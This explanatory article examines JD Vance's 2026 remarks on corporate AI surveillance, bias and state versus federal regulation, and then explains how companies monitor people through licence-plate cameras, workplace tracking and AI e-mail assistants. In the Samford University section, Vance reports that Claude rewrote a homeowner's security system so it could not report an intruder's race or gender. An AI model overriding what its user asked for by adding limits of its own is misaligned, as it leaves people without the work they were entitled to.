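# JD Vance's February 2026 remarks on companies using AI to surveil Americans

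## What did Vance say in the interview?

Vice President JD Vance gave an interview on 17 February 2026 to Martha MacCallum, host of the Fox News programme *The Story with Martha MacCallum*. Among many other things, he said he worried about companies using artificial intelligence (AI) to surveil Americans. He also said he worried about invasions of privacy and political bias, and he talked about whether the country would end up with one set of AI rules and who would write them.

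Vance's remarks were brief. Most of the published wording comes from the news and entertainment site MEAWW and The Washington Times, which together quote about 150 words of his on AI, ten of them about surveillance. Small differences in wording therefore matter, and some reports attributed stronger views to him than his quoted words support.

### The setting

MacCallum interviewed Vance at Fox's studios in New York. Fox Nation, the company's streaming service, lists the conversation at 21 minutes in its series *A Martha Maccallum Interview* (2025). Besides AI, they discussed nuclear negotiations with Iran, the cost of housing, the November 2026 midterm elections, Vance's own prospects for 2028, and immigration enforcement after the fatal shootings of two protesters in Minneapolis.

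An exchange about polling made headlines. MacCallum cited a Fox News survey from late January in which 52% of voters preferred the Democratic candidate for Congress and 46% the Republican. Vance acknowledged that such a result "would not be good", The Daily Beast reported, but told her that "we always think Fox News has the worst polling" and said the president agreed. The Daily Signal's *Vance Rejects Midterm Poll* (2026) reported the rest of his answer, in which he said that average take-home pay fell by about $3,000 over the four Biden years and rose by about $1,200 in Trump's first year. The Washington Examiner's *Vance denies rivalry with Rubio amid 2028 speculation* (2026) led with his relationship with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Neither The Daily Signal's article nor the Examiner's mentions AI.

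Fox did not emphasize the AI passage either. Fox News's headlines for its clips that day concern Iran and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's appearance at the Munich Security Conference, and a third clip leads with the "long term dividends" that Vance expected from the administration's first year. The Fox Nation listing mentions Iran, the economy and Rubio. The summary of the podcast version, Fox News Radio's *Vice President JD Vance & The Road To The Midterms*, mentions AI only as "the need for national artificial intelligence regulations" and does not mention surveillance or privacy.

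The personal finance site Market Realist quoted the surveillance remark from Reuters a day after the broadcast, in *JD Vance is worried about companies quietly using AI to monitor Americans* (2026). Its version matches MEAWW's except for one missing "and", so the wording is probably accurate.

### The three worries

MEAWW's *‘The worst’: JD Vance takes aim at Fox News polling* (2026) gives the fullest account of Vance's answer. Neither it nor The Washington Times quotes MacCallum's question, so it is unclear whether she raised surveillance or Vance brought it up unprompted. The difference matters because a worry that a politician volunteers is better evidence of his priorities than one he agrees to when an interviewer suggests it.

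According to MEAWW, Vance began by saying, "I worry about companies using artificial intelligence to surveil Americans." Surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of information about people's movements, communications or behaviour by a company or a government. Vance mentioned only companies. He did not say whether any were already doing this, to whom, or on what scale, so he could have meant a current practice or a future danger.

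Vance next mentioned invasions of privacy, without saying who was responsible. The phrase covers inferring private facts about people as well as watching them, and much of what AI adds in this area is inference. Software can use other data to work out things a person never disclosed, such as their health or political views. A shop's software might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, for example. Some of the data used comes from data brokers, companies that gather personal data from many sources and sell it. Vance didn't use the terms "inference" or "data broker", and his quoted words don't show whether he had either in mind.

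Vance put the most emphasis on his third worry, political bias. It was the only one he said he worried about "a lot" and the only one for which he gave an example. He said Google's search engine had been "so biased in a left-wing direction" that he thought it had "actually changed America's political system". MEAWW's paraphrase of his remarks, rather than a direct quotation, dates the alleged bias to 2020 and 2021, which include the presidential election Joe Biden won and the first year of his term.

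Vance made two claims in that sentence. He stated flatly that the results leaned left, but he put "I think" before the claim that this changed the "political system." The second claim is also vaguer, since such a change could mean a different election result, a lasting shift in what voters believe, or a change in how institutions work. He cited no study or particular search. The evidence on Google could well support the first claim without supporting the second.

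He then said, "I don't want that to happen with artificial intelligence," treating Google as a precedent. He did not spell out the reasoning, but presumably it is that citizens could come to get political information through a few AI products, as they now do through a search engine, and that a consistent slant in the answers would then reach a great many people at once. This argument is about political slant and does not support his initial worry about surveillance, since either can occur without the other.

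Vance raised these worries but said that, for the moment, the administration thought the technology was developing in a way that could "create a lot of good prosperity for the American people". He closed with "And right now, the White House is on top of it."

That last sentence is the only one MEAWW quotes about what anyone was doing in response, and it is hard to know how much weight to give it, because being "on top of" a problem can mean monitoring it or having it under control. MEAWW paraphrases Vance as saying the White House was focused on addressing the risks, which is a reasonable reading, though he mentioned no measure that would show it. He also said "right now" twice, once about the technology and once about the White House, so both judgements were about February 2026 and he left himself room to revise them.

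### One set of rules, and whose

The Washington Times (2026) reports Vance's remarks on regulation, but not whether they came before or after the worries. Vance said that "eventually you're going to have some standard applied", either a federal standard or "one state standard dominating". He said the "worst possible outcome" would be for "far-left California" to "dominate the entire AI regulatory map". He added that this was what Californians wanted, and that "we need to be a little bit safer there".

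In the quotation, Vance predicted that one standard would win out and said he did not want California to set it, but he did not say that Congress should pass one. The Washington Times nevertheless introduces the quotation by reporting that, to Vance, one regulatory standard "is the only way to go", and Fox News Radio's summary describes him as defending the need for national rules. Both go slightly further than he did, although a federal standard is the obvious alternative if one standard is coming and California's would be the worst.

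Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject, was also his own government's policy. In December 2025 Trump had signed an executive order intended to block states from writing their own AI rules, Fortune (2026) reported, and a month after the interview the White House called for a national framework. Two days before Vance spoke to MacCallum, the White House sent lawmakers in Republican-led Utah a one-line memo opposing a Republican member's bill on transparency and child safety at large AI developers, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

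California has no power to legislate for Texas, but the usual explanation for how one state's rules could dominate the others is market size. A company that sells everywhere may find it cheaper to build one product that meets the strictest large state's rules than to keep a separate version for each state. *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this the California Effect and says the state's lawmakers believe its population of nearly 40 million will make their rules the national standard.

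Vance's claim about what Californians want has some support. A week before the interview, Scott Wiener, the state senator who proposed California's AI safety law, SB 53, said that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But Wiener was talking about a federal standard, which national lawmakers would choose to copy from California, rather than California setting the rules for everyone by default.

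The closing remark about being "safer" could mean safer from California's politics or more careful about how the country regulates AI. The first reading better fits the sentences before the remark.

The passage has no connection to surveillance. Vance's stated objection to California, that it is far-left, concerns who writes the rules and leaves open what they should require. He had also cited bias when he linked Google to state regulation before. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he defended a proposed federal bar on state AI rules by recalling "how woke the Google searches got", according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill*. Nothing he said to MacCallum rules out a national standard that restricts what companies do with personal data, or one that leaves them freer than California would.

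### What he left out

In the passages that MEAWW and The Washington Times quote, Vance named only one company, Google, and criticized it for slanted search results. He did not accuse any company of surveillance or mention specific practices, such as face recognition, location tracking or employee monitoring. He did not mention any bill, agency or existing law, or propose a remedy for the surveillance he said he worried about. Government surveillance did not come up in these passages either.

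Some reports filled these gaps. Market Realist added the word "quietly", which Vance had not used, to its headline. It also supported his remark with a relevant example of its own, a lawsuit that accused Google of using its Gemini AI to read users' private e-mails.

The Saudi newspaper Okaz went further, reporting in Arabic and English that Vance called privacy violations and political bias a real challenge that "requires stricter oversight and legislation". Okaz put only the phrase about surveillance of Americans in quotation marks; the call for legislation is in the newspaper's own words. Vance may have made such a call in a part of the conversation that the American outlets did not quote, but this seems unlikely. He thought the White House was already handling the problem, so he had no evident reason to ask for stricter oversight in the same answer, and when he did discuss regulation,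 he warned that the wrong state would write it.

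## What had Vance said about AI before, and what has he said since?

Vance's account of who uses AI for surveillance has changed much more than his other views on AI. A year before he told MacCallum that he worried about companies, he warned about AI surveillance by foreign governments. In June 2026 he named both governments and corporations. The remarks that news outlets quoted that autumn didn't mention surveillance. In them, he went back to criticizing slanted chatbots and AI companies that ask for regulation.

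### Paris, February 2025

Vance addressed the AI Action Summit, an international conference in Paris, on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", stay free of ideological bias and help workers. He warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". But he also said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal's *Vance outlines open forward looking AI agenda* (2025).

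Late in the speech, Vance said that hostile foreign adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and that some authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI to strengthen their surveillance and capture foreign data. He said the administration would block such efforts, "full stop". He didn't name a country in that passage, but he then warned against cheap, subsidized cameras and 5G network equipment from authoritarian states. The Daily Signal took the Chinese Communist Party to be one of his targets.

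In the Paris speech, Vance associated AI surveillance with foreign states, while his concern about American companies was censorship and bias. He said that AI would not bring a new industrial revolution if "massive players" came to dominate it and used it to "censor or control users' thoughts". His example was image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.

Vance knew the case against corporate data collection. He warned other governments against cheap foreign technology by quoting a saying he had learned in Silicon Valley, "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the ...". People usually say this about free online services, many of them American, that make their money from users' data.

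Vance also said that the companies with the strongest market position were often the ones demanding regulation, and that politicians should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or "the incumbent". He said AI would "never replace human beings" and promised American workers "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions.

On the same visit, he compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He said both were "dangerous in the wrong hands" but could serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. In 2025 he worried mostly about AI in foreign hands. When he criticized American companies on Theo Von's podcast, he again complained about slant.

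### Governments and corporations, June 2026

Vance's fullest statement on surveillance came four months after the Fox interview. Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, interviewed him on 15 June 2026 and released the conversation three days later. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Bartlett asked whether Vance feared unemployment. Vance said other things scared him more, talked about jobs and inequality, and then brought up surveillance himself. The Fox quotations don't show whether he raised the subject himself, so this exchange is probably the best evidence that the worry is his own.

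Vance said that a friend had once called AI "fundamentally a communist technology", because it allows "governments and corporations to surveil people" in profound new ways. "And that scares me a lot," he added. He didn't name the friend, but a likely candidate is the investor Peter Thiel, who said in 2018 that AI was communist and cryptocurrency libertarian. *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension*, a Chronicles article critical of both men, reports that Thiel hired Vance in 2016 and gave at least $10 million to his Senate campaign. It also points to the federal contracts won by Thiel's company Palantir.

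Vance then said, as an example, that he did not want an AI-powered social credit system, which would score people on their conduct and use the score to grant or deny them services. He also did not want a person to be unable to buy a beer because "some tech CEO" had assigned a score using an algorithm that "nobody actually understands".

This goes well beyond what he had told MacCallum. Before a shop refuses the beer, a company has to collect a lot of information about the customer, software has to turn it into a score, and the shop has to act on that score. Surveillance is only the first step. The complaint that nobody understands the algorithm is a further objection, because a customer who can't find out how the software reached a score can hardly dispute it, even if they willingly handed over all the data.

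The example is also an odd fit for the word "communist", since the villain is a chief executive, not a state official. Vance presumably meant that AI concentrates control over people, whoever has that control. He did not say which governments he had in mind, and his wording does not exclude the American one.

He offered Bartlett no remedy for surveillance, but he outlined one for inequality, which he discussed at much greater length. He argued that more people were in work at the end of the Industrial Revolution than before it, so he did not expect mass unemployment from AI. But he said the rich had also become far richer, and that fascism and communism followed in much of Europe. He credited Pope Leo XIII, who wrote a famous encyclical on capital and labour, with the alternative of collective bargaining between workers and employers. Vance preferred this to letting AI companies pile up trillions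 of dollars and then taxing them. He called labour unions "a very important model" but admitted that he had not "quite figured out" how this would work with AI.

Bartlett also raised Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the big AI companies. Vance replied that Trump liked the idea of the government taking some stake, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund. Vance did not clearly endorse the idea himself. Such a stake would make the government a part-owner of the AI companies, and he had just named both as watchers.

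### Companies that ask for rules

Vance gave the Bartlett interview while promoting his book *Communion*, and the publicity tour continued into July with nearly three hours on Joe Rogan's podcast. Axios' *Vance enters the media lion's den* covers his comments to Rogan on Iran and the Jeffrey Epstein files but none on AI.

He discussed AI again around the start of September, in very different terms, on the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford's show. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported that, when asked about the end times, he said there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some of what was happening at AI companies. He said a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him "very uncomfortable", and he called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic".

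In the remarks that Axios quoted, Vance's objection to people asking chatbots about a troubled marriage was spiritual and did not involve surveillance. He could also have raised privacy, since these people are giving a company very private information.

Vance's next statements on AI were about regulation. In September the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that companies and governments needed time to find and reduce the dangers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. When reporters asked Vance about this on 14 September, he said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

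IANS, an Indian news agency, observed that he neither named a company nor explained what the companies stood to gain. The Paris speech suggests that established firms want rules that protect them from competitors. He had also told Bartlett that frightening predictions worked as "viral marketing" for the companies that made them, so by September he had two reasons to distrust an AI executive who sounds alarmed. Either reason could be right in a particular case, but neither bears on whether the danger is real, since a company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs.

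Vance said that day that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules so the rules would last. He was a little more open to regulation than he had been on Fox, and more open than Trump, who had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Sunil reported.

Vance also told the reporters, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything." Three months earlier he had said that AI surveillance scared him a lot, and he had described an AI score that stops people from buying beer. Taken literally, "anything" would include surveillance, but the September questions were about whether AI development was too dangerous to continue at its current pace, so the two statements don't quite contradict each other.

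His tone hardened within days. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reported that he had criticized developers for demanding global governance while continuing to build advanced systems. According to Andersen's *Bygger ni Frankenstein* (2026), in the Swedish business paper Realtid, he said that anyone building "Frankenstein" should press the stop button themselves if the work became dangerous. In early October, Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reported, he likened the excitement over AI, and governments' attempts to regulate it, to the official response to COVID-19. He presumably meant that governments were about to overreact.

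### Samford University, December 2026

On 1 December, a few weeks after the Republicans' heavy losses in the midterm elections, Vance spoke to more than 2,500 people at Samford University, a Christian university in Alabama. He said the people who create almost every powerful AI model, with "the possible exception of Elon Musk", are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He added that without "accountability to the American people", these developers would build their worldview into every search and chat and filter what people see. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) has the fullest quotations.

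This repeats Vance's complaint in Paris and resembles what he told MacCallum about Google, with religion added. He again portrayed the companies as censors. He asked of the machines, "who do they answer to?" That question could have led naturally to surveillance, but in the quoted passages he applied it to who profits from AI and who controls information.

His one example did involve a surveillance device. He said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Vance did not say whose house it was or what the owner had asked for, so it is hard to tell whether Claude overrode an instruction or made a choice the owner had left open. If it happened as he described, the owner has a fair complaint. But software that sorts people on camera by race and gender makes inferences about them, and a company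 could use the same software on customers or passers-by. Vance objected that the system recorded too little about a person. A householder watching for burglars is very different from a company watching the public, and he may not have connected the two.

He also said that "the robot is trying to take away our right to free speech", and promised that no robot would ever take it away. The First Amendment protects people against the government, so a private chatbot that filters its answers doesn't violate it, though it may mislead its users. A law dictating what the chatbot must say might well violate it.

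After the speech, in Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026), Larry Ward, who runs the technology firm Market Rithm, agreed with Vance about the bias and argued that developers could fix it by drawing on a wider range of sources if they wanted to. The media critic Parker Molloy criticized the exemption for Musk in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias* (2026), calling him "the one guy who's been caught doing it". The exemption weakens Vance's argument regardless of the evidence about Musk's chatbot. If the danger is that an unaccountable owner can build a worldview into a chatbot's answers, it applies to conservative owners too.

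### A doctrine or a campaign?

Commentators have read all this in two ways. Some think Vance has a settled position, optimistic about what the technology can produce and populist about who should control it and share in the gains. The title of The Atlantic's June profile, *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), at least implies that he has one. Others think he is preparing to run for president. In the bluntest version of this reading, published in the online magazine Salon in September, *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) called his stance a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

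A good deal of what Vance has said is consistent over time, which supports the first reading. His "Trojan horse" remark restates an argument he made in Paris nineteen months earlier. He complained about political slant in Paris, on Fox and at Samford, and in both Paris and the Bartlett interview he based his hopes for workers on "a seat at the table." He has also brought up religion outside Christian audiences, telling Bartlett, an agnostic, about Leo XIII and regretting that Hollywood no longer consulted religious leaders about its films as it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Such consultation may be roughly the kind of accountability he had in mind when he criticized secular developers at Samford.

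The "Frankenstein" remark is harder to reconcile with his other statements. It leaves the decision to stop with the heads of AI companies, whose scoring algorithms he had said in June that he feared and whose lack of accountability he would attack in December. Vance could answer that he wants to hold companies to account through bargaining power instead of regulators, which is roughly what he told Bartlett about wages. That would only partly address surveillance, because a union might win limits on how an employer monitors its staff, but nobody bargains for a shopper whose data a broker has sold.

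Axios described the summer's interviews as groundwork for an expected 2028 presidential campaign, although Vance insists that he isn't focused on one. His themes suited his audiences: he talked about satanic marriage advice with a Christian podcaster and about secular programmers at a Christian university. The Alabama Baptist's *Vice President Vance addresses Samford University students* (2026) reports that he spent all but the last five minutes of a 40-minute speech there on where Republicans should direct their efforts, and indicated that he wanted to lead the party towards new goals. That is close to a campaign speech, but a politician who sincerely held these views would also campaign on them, and much of the material dates from his first month in office.

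So the two readings are compatible, and his speeches alone can't show how sincere he is. Taking a political risk, such as supporting a privacy bill that Trump or his own donors opposed, would be better evidence. He took no such risk in any of these remarks.

Surveillance fits neither reading particularly well. If it were central to a doctrine, or a promising campaign theme, Vance would probably keep returning to it. He raised it in February and again, more forcefully, in June, then apparently dropped it. The simplest explanation is that he is sincerely concerned about surveillance but gives it fairly low priority.

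Vance did not follow his remarks with a concrete privacy proposal, such as a limit on what companies may collect, a right to see or challenge an AI score, or a rule for data brokers. The firmest rule he stated was about weapons. He told Air Force Academy graduates in 2026 that humans, not machines, must make "decisions over life and death". In a passage about AI and jobs, The Atlantic said it was unclear how his thinking would translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine that this was unsurprising, since no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force.

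That defence works less well for privacy, where governments have had laws to copy for years. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data across the whole economy. Vance mentioned it in Paris, but as an example of regulation that burdens small firms with "endless legal compliance costs".

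## How can companies use AI to monitor people?

A company would need five steps to produce and use the score Vance described to Bartlett, which could stop someone from buying a beer. The company would collect data, link the records to one person, draw inferences about that person, turn the inferences into a score, and act on it. Companies could do all of this before modern AI, but AI makes some of the steps much cheaper and lets software work with material it used to handle badly, such as video and ordinary conversation.

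### From data to decision

Companies can collect personal data with very little AI. Phones record where their owners go, card companies record purchases, and messaging services record who writes to whom. AI mainly increases how much data is worth keeping. Hours of street video are little use to a company if an employee has to watch them, but they become valuable once software can describe what is in each frame.

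To link records from different places, a company usually needs a shared identifier, such as a phone number, an e-mail address or a licence plate. AI can sometimes match records without one, by recognizing a face, or a car with a dented door and a particular sticker. Location records alone can also connect people. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Spying*, gives the example of searching for phones that are near a particular phone more often than usual, which may mean someone is following its owner.

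AI probably adds most to monitoring by drawing inferences from records. A car that stops outside a cancer clinic every Tuesday may belong to a patient, a relative or a nurse, and other records can help show which. An older program could work this out if someone had written the rule in advance, but a current AI model can go through the records and suggest conclusions that nobody told it to look for.

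A score then reduces those conclusions to a number or label that a clerk or another program can use without seeing the evidence, so a probable inference starts to look like a fact. Errors also accumulate when a company scores everyone. In an invented example, a retailer's software looks for thieves among a million customers, 1,000 of whom steal. It catches 90% of the thieves and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers. That means it flags 900 thieves and 9,990 honest people, so about eleven of every twelve people it flags are innocent.

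Finally, the company acts by refusing a customer, calling the police or changing a price. A price change is the hardest of these to notice, because a shopper can't tell whether other people pay less. Fortune's *Surveillance* page reports that in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission moved to make retailers disclose such "personalized pricing".

### From watching to understanding

Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying, though Vance's word "surveillance" presumably covers both. In Schneier's sense, a detective conducting surveillance reports where a person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while a detective who is spying bugs the person's house or taps their phone and reports what they said.

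Surveillance used to be expensive because somebody had to follow the target. Phones and computers removed that cost by tracking people automatically. Spying on what people said stayed expensive for longer. A government could record a million calls, but people still had to listen to them, and filtering for particular words was crude and easy to evade. Schneier argues that the need for human labour always limited mass spying, and that AI removes this limit. A model can summarize conversations, sort them by topic and list who is discussing what.

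Schneier gives no prices, but rough arithmetic shows how much AI could reduce the cost of reading messages. A clerk who needs a minute to read and classify each e-mail would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work, to get through a million of them. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $333,000. If each e-mail is 200 words long and a model costs $1 for every million words it reads, the model could do the same job for $200. The wage, reading speed and model price are all assumptions, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Even at a hundred times that price, the model would cost $20,000, or 6% of the clerk's wages.

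Because AI can read conversations at little cost, the watcher also doesn't need to start with a suspect. Anyone who has saved the conversations can ask an AI who talked about a subject last month, or who is planning to attend a political protest, and pick targets from the answer.

Schneier admits that the models miss things and make mistakes. But he says people do too, and that the models are improving fast and can run in millions of copies. That answer is good enough for an advertiser, because a wrong guess wastes one advertisement. It is weaker for an employer or a police force, whose mistakes can take away someone's job or freedom.

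Schneier also predicts that companies will use AI in these ways, because advertisers will demand the results. His main evidence is Gmail. Google once used the content of people's e-mails to personalize advertisements, and he thinks it "almost certainly" stopped because the keyword data was too poor to be useful. If so, better software could bring the practice back. But he is guessing at Google's reasons, and the company may have stopped because it thought its users disliked the practice.

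Schneier cites a Google Cloud blog post about a car company that already feeds passengers' conversations to Google's Gemini AI, which sorts them by content and issues alerts about risky situations. This may well make passengers safer, but it is still spying in Schneier's sense of the word.

### Licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs the best-documented American system. Its cameras record the license plate and other characteristics of every passing vehicle, and thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share the data, according to Rankin and Lauer's (2026) Associated Press article, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. The company says it has more than 120,000 cameras in its network and more than 6,000 municipal customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*.

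Police have used plate readers since the late 1990s. *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (Marlow, 2026), Senate testimony on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), blames their recent spread on venture capital and AI. The ACLU campaigns against the cameras, so it has reason to stress what is new about them, but the software has plainly changed what police can search for. A basic plate reader requires a plate number, while Flock's "FreeForm" tool lets an officer type a description. *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow Even More Pervasive* (Laperruque, 2026), a commentary by another critic, cites reporting that police regularly use the tool to look for people, and documented cases in which officers searched for Trump flags and bumper stickers. Those searches raise both of Vance's concerns, surveillance and political bias.

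Misuse by individual officers is well established. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that The Washington Post had found at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted over misuse of Flock's system and other plate readers, including to stalk girlfriends and ex-wives, and had later confirmed more than a dozen further cases. Some of these remain accusations. In August 2026, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees it accused of looking up friends and family or letting an outside officer use the system. The department said it found the misuse through Flock's own audit tool, which is a point in the company's favour. But nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%, as the ACLU (2026) observed.

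Federal agencies had much wider access to Flock's network than the company had first indicated. In August 2025, 404 Media used records from three police departments to show that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) regularly searched the network, in *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One police department said it hadn't known it was sharing data with the agency. The Record reported that Flock acknowledged "limited pilots" with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Flock said the pilots were meant to fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution, and it paused them. In Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), its chief executive, Garrett Langley, promised to correct the public record where the company had "inadvertently provided incomplete information". Illinois's secretary of state said CBP's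 access to the state's data had broken a 2023 state law, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025).

Despite the pause, ICE and CBP can still get Flock's data indirectly. The Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* reported in August 2026 that Flock doesn't sell to either agency, but local and state police who have the data can share it. 404 Media found that Florida's wildlife agency had run searches labelled as immigration work for ICE, each covering more than 5,000 Flock networks. Cameras can also help ICE find people without anyone typing a search, because the system checks each passing plate against "hotlists" of wanted vehicles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) that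 one list in use across the country targets immigrants on ICE's behalf.

A border agency programme that the AP uncovered uses all five steps. Plate readers collect the data, the plate links sightings of the same car, and AI software looks for driving patterns it classes as "suspicious" and flags cars for officers to stop. The AP found that officers had stopped, searched and in some cases arrested people as a result. The agency used cameras as far from the border as Chicago and generally kept the system out of arrest reports, according to the Wednesday Journal, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs. The agency told the AP that the programme was meant to stop drug smuggling and human trafficking. Smugglers, like shoplifters, are rare, so unless the software is extremely accurate, most of the drivers it flags will be innocent people who, for example, took a back road at an odd hour.

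In August 2026, Flock announced that it will require a case code for every search and lock out users whose searches look abnormal. Police departments will be able to choose which offences outside agencies may search their data for, which will let them block immigration searches. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) also recommended that agencies keep data for seven days instead of the previous standard of 30. These restrictions are real, but they depend heavily on honest users. The ACLU says officers got past an earlier filter on search reasons by typing "investigation", or even "hehehe". Agencies can also choose to keep data for longer. As Laperruque pointed out about the border programme, a shorter retention period doesn't restrict a system that assesses each car as it passes.

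Police credit plate readers with finding missing people and tracking violent suspects, and the cameras helped in the search for the gunman in a fatal shooting at Brown University. Flock says its technology plays a role in 12% of solved crimes in the United States, but that doesn't mean it was the reason police solved them. Laperruque says there is no real evidence that plate readers have caused major drops in crime. They could still help solve individual cases without having that effect.

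Whether Flock is an example of what Vance feared depends on whether the company or its customers are considered to be doing the surveillance. Flock says its customers own the data, and most people documented searching it are police officers. But Flock built the network, and the network's design determined how easily an officer in one state could look up a driver in another. TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional* reported that a federal judge in Oklahoma described plate readers in October 2026 as a form of indiscriminate mass surveillance.

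### Home cameras

Flock also came close to connecting its cameras with home doorbell cameras through a partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business. Ring ended the partnership in February 2026 after a backlash against its Super Bowl advertisement, according to a headline linked on Techdirt's *flock* page. The advertisement promoted a feature that uses AI to search neighbours' cameras for lost dogs.

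There was a backlash and the partnership ended, but neither shows that Ring used the feature to track people. The worry is still understandable, because the same kind of software can look for a person as well as a dog, and Flock's customers already search video that way. Consent is also harder to get than in most arrangements, because a homeowner can agree to let a company search the porch camera's video but can't agree for the people walking past.

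The dispute would have been a timely example for Vance, whose interview with MacCallum took place the same month.

### Monitoring at work

Employers have more power over the people they monitor than a camera company does, because they can discipline or fire them. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) says that some American firms monitor keystrokes or even facial expressions to see who is underperforming and whether staff follow company policies. Employers can also do this on remote workers' home computers, and the law often doesn't require them to disclose it.

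Companies can record keystrokes without AI, but a keystroke count is a poor measure of how well someone is doing their job. With AI, companies can also judge what an employee was writing, or guess from their face whether they were paying attention. These judgments are more open to dispute than a keystroke count, since an employee who looks bored may be thinking.

Data about workers can also be used for purposes other than checking their performance, or shared with other companies. In April 2026 Fortune reported that Meta would start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools. An AP story that Fortune carried in August reported that monitoring apps had shared workers' data with Facebook and a Russian search engine. There is good evidence that employers monitor workers, but much less on how many American employers use AI to score their staff or how often a score leads to a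 dismissal.

### Assistants that read e-mail

An AI assistant has to read a user's e-mail to draft replies or find a flight booking. Whether this amounts to surveillance depends largely on who benefits. If only the user sees the results, the assistant is doing roughly what a secretary would, but a company that keeps what it learns in order to profile the user is monitoring them.

*Thele v. Google*, a lawsuit that Market Realist mentioned alongside Vance's remark, alleges something close to the second case. Two users filed it in California in November 2025 as a proposed class action. They said Google used to ask people to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, then turned it on by default without their knowledge. According to Claims Journal (2025), they accused Google of using Gemini to "access and exploit" users' whole recorded history of private communications, including every e-mail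 and attachment. They sued mainly under a 1967 California law against secret wiretapping.

Google denied wrongdoing. In its best-known public statement from that month, it was responding to a different accusation then spreading on social media. Google said that it had not changed anyone's settings, that Gmail's "smart features" had existed for years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train the Gemini model, according to BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* (2025). All of that could be true even if Gemini read users' mail to summarize it.

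Google's help pages say that people who turn on smart features agree to let the company use their content and activity to personalize its products, and that it may use the data to improve those features. The features are off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan, but the United States is not on that list. The technology site ZDNet found the settings on by default in three accounts, two of them newly created. A BGR writer checked three more accounts and found mixed settings, including one account where features he had disabled long ago were still off. These findings are consistent with Google's statement that it had changed nobody's settings, but they also suggest that many Americans never actively chose theirs.

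Google argued that the users had not identified any specific communication that it had accessed, let alone misused. Judge Noel Wise agreed and dismissed the case on 7 July 2026, but allowed the users to refile. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quoted her as writing that the users had not observed Gemini using their data, for instance through targeted advertisements. She also held that the users could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. Vivian Wen, a lawyer whose colleagues defend technology companies in privacy cases, concluded from the case that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool actually did, not just what it could do.

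The ruling therefore does not settle whether Gemini read these users' mail. It also sets a test that is hard for ordinary users to meet, since the record of what the software opened is on Google's computers. A targeted advertisement might reveal that their mail had been read, but customers would have no evidence if a company used the data less visibly. Gmail users filed an amended complaint in August, apparently in the same case, according to MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026).

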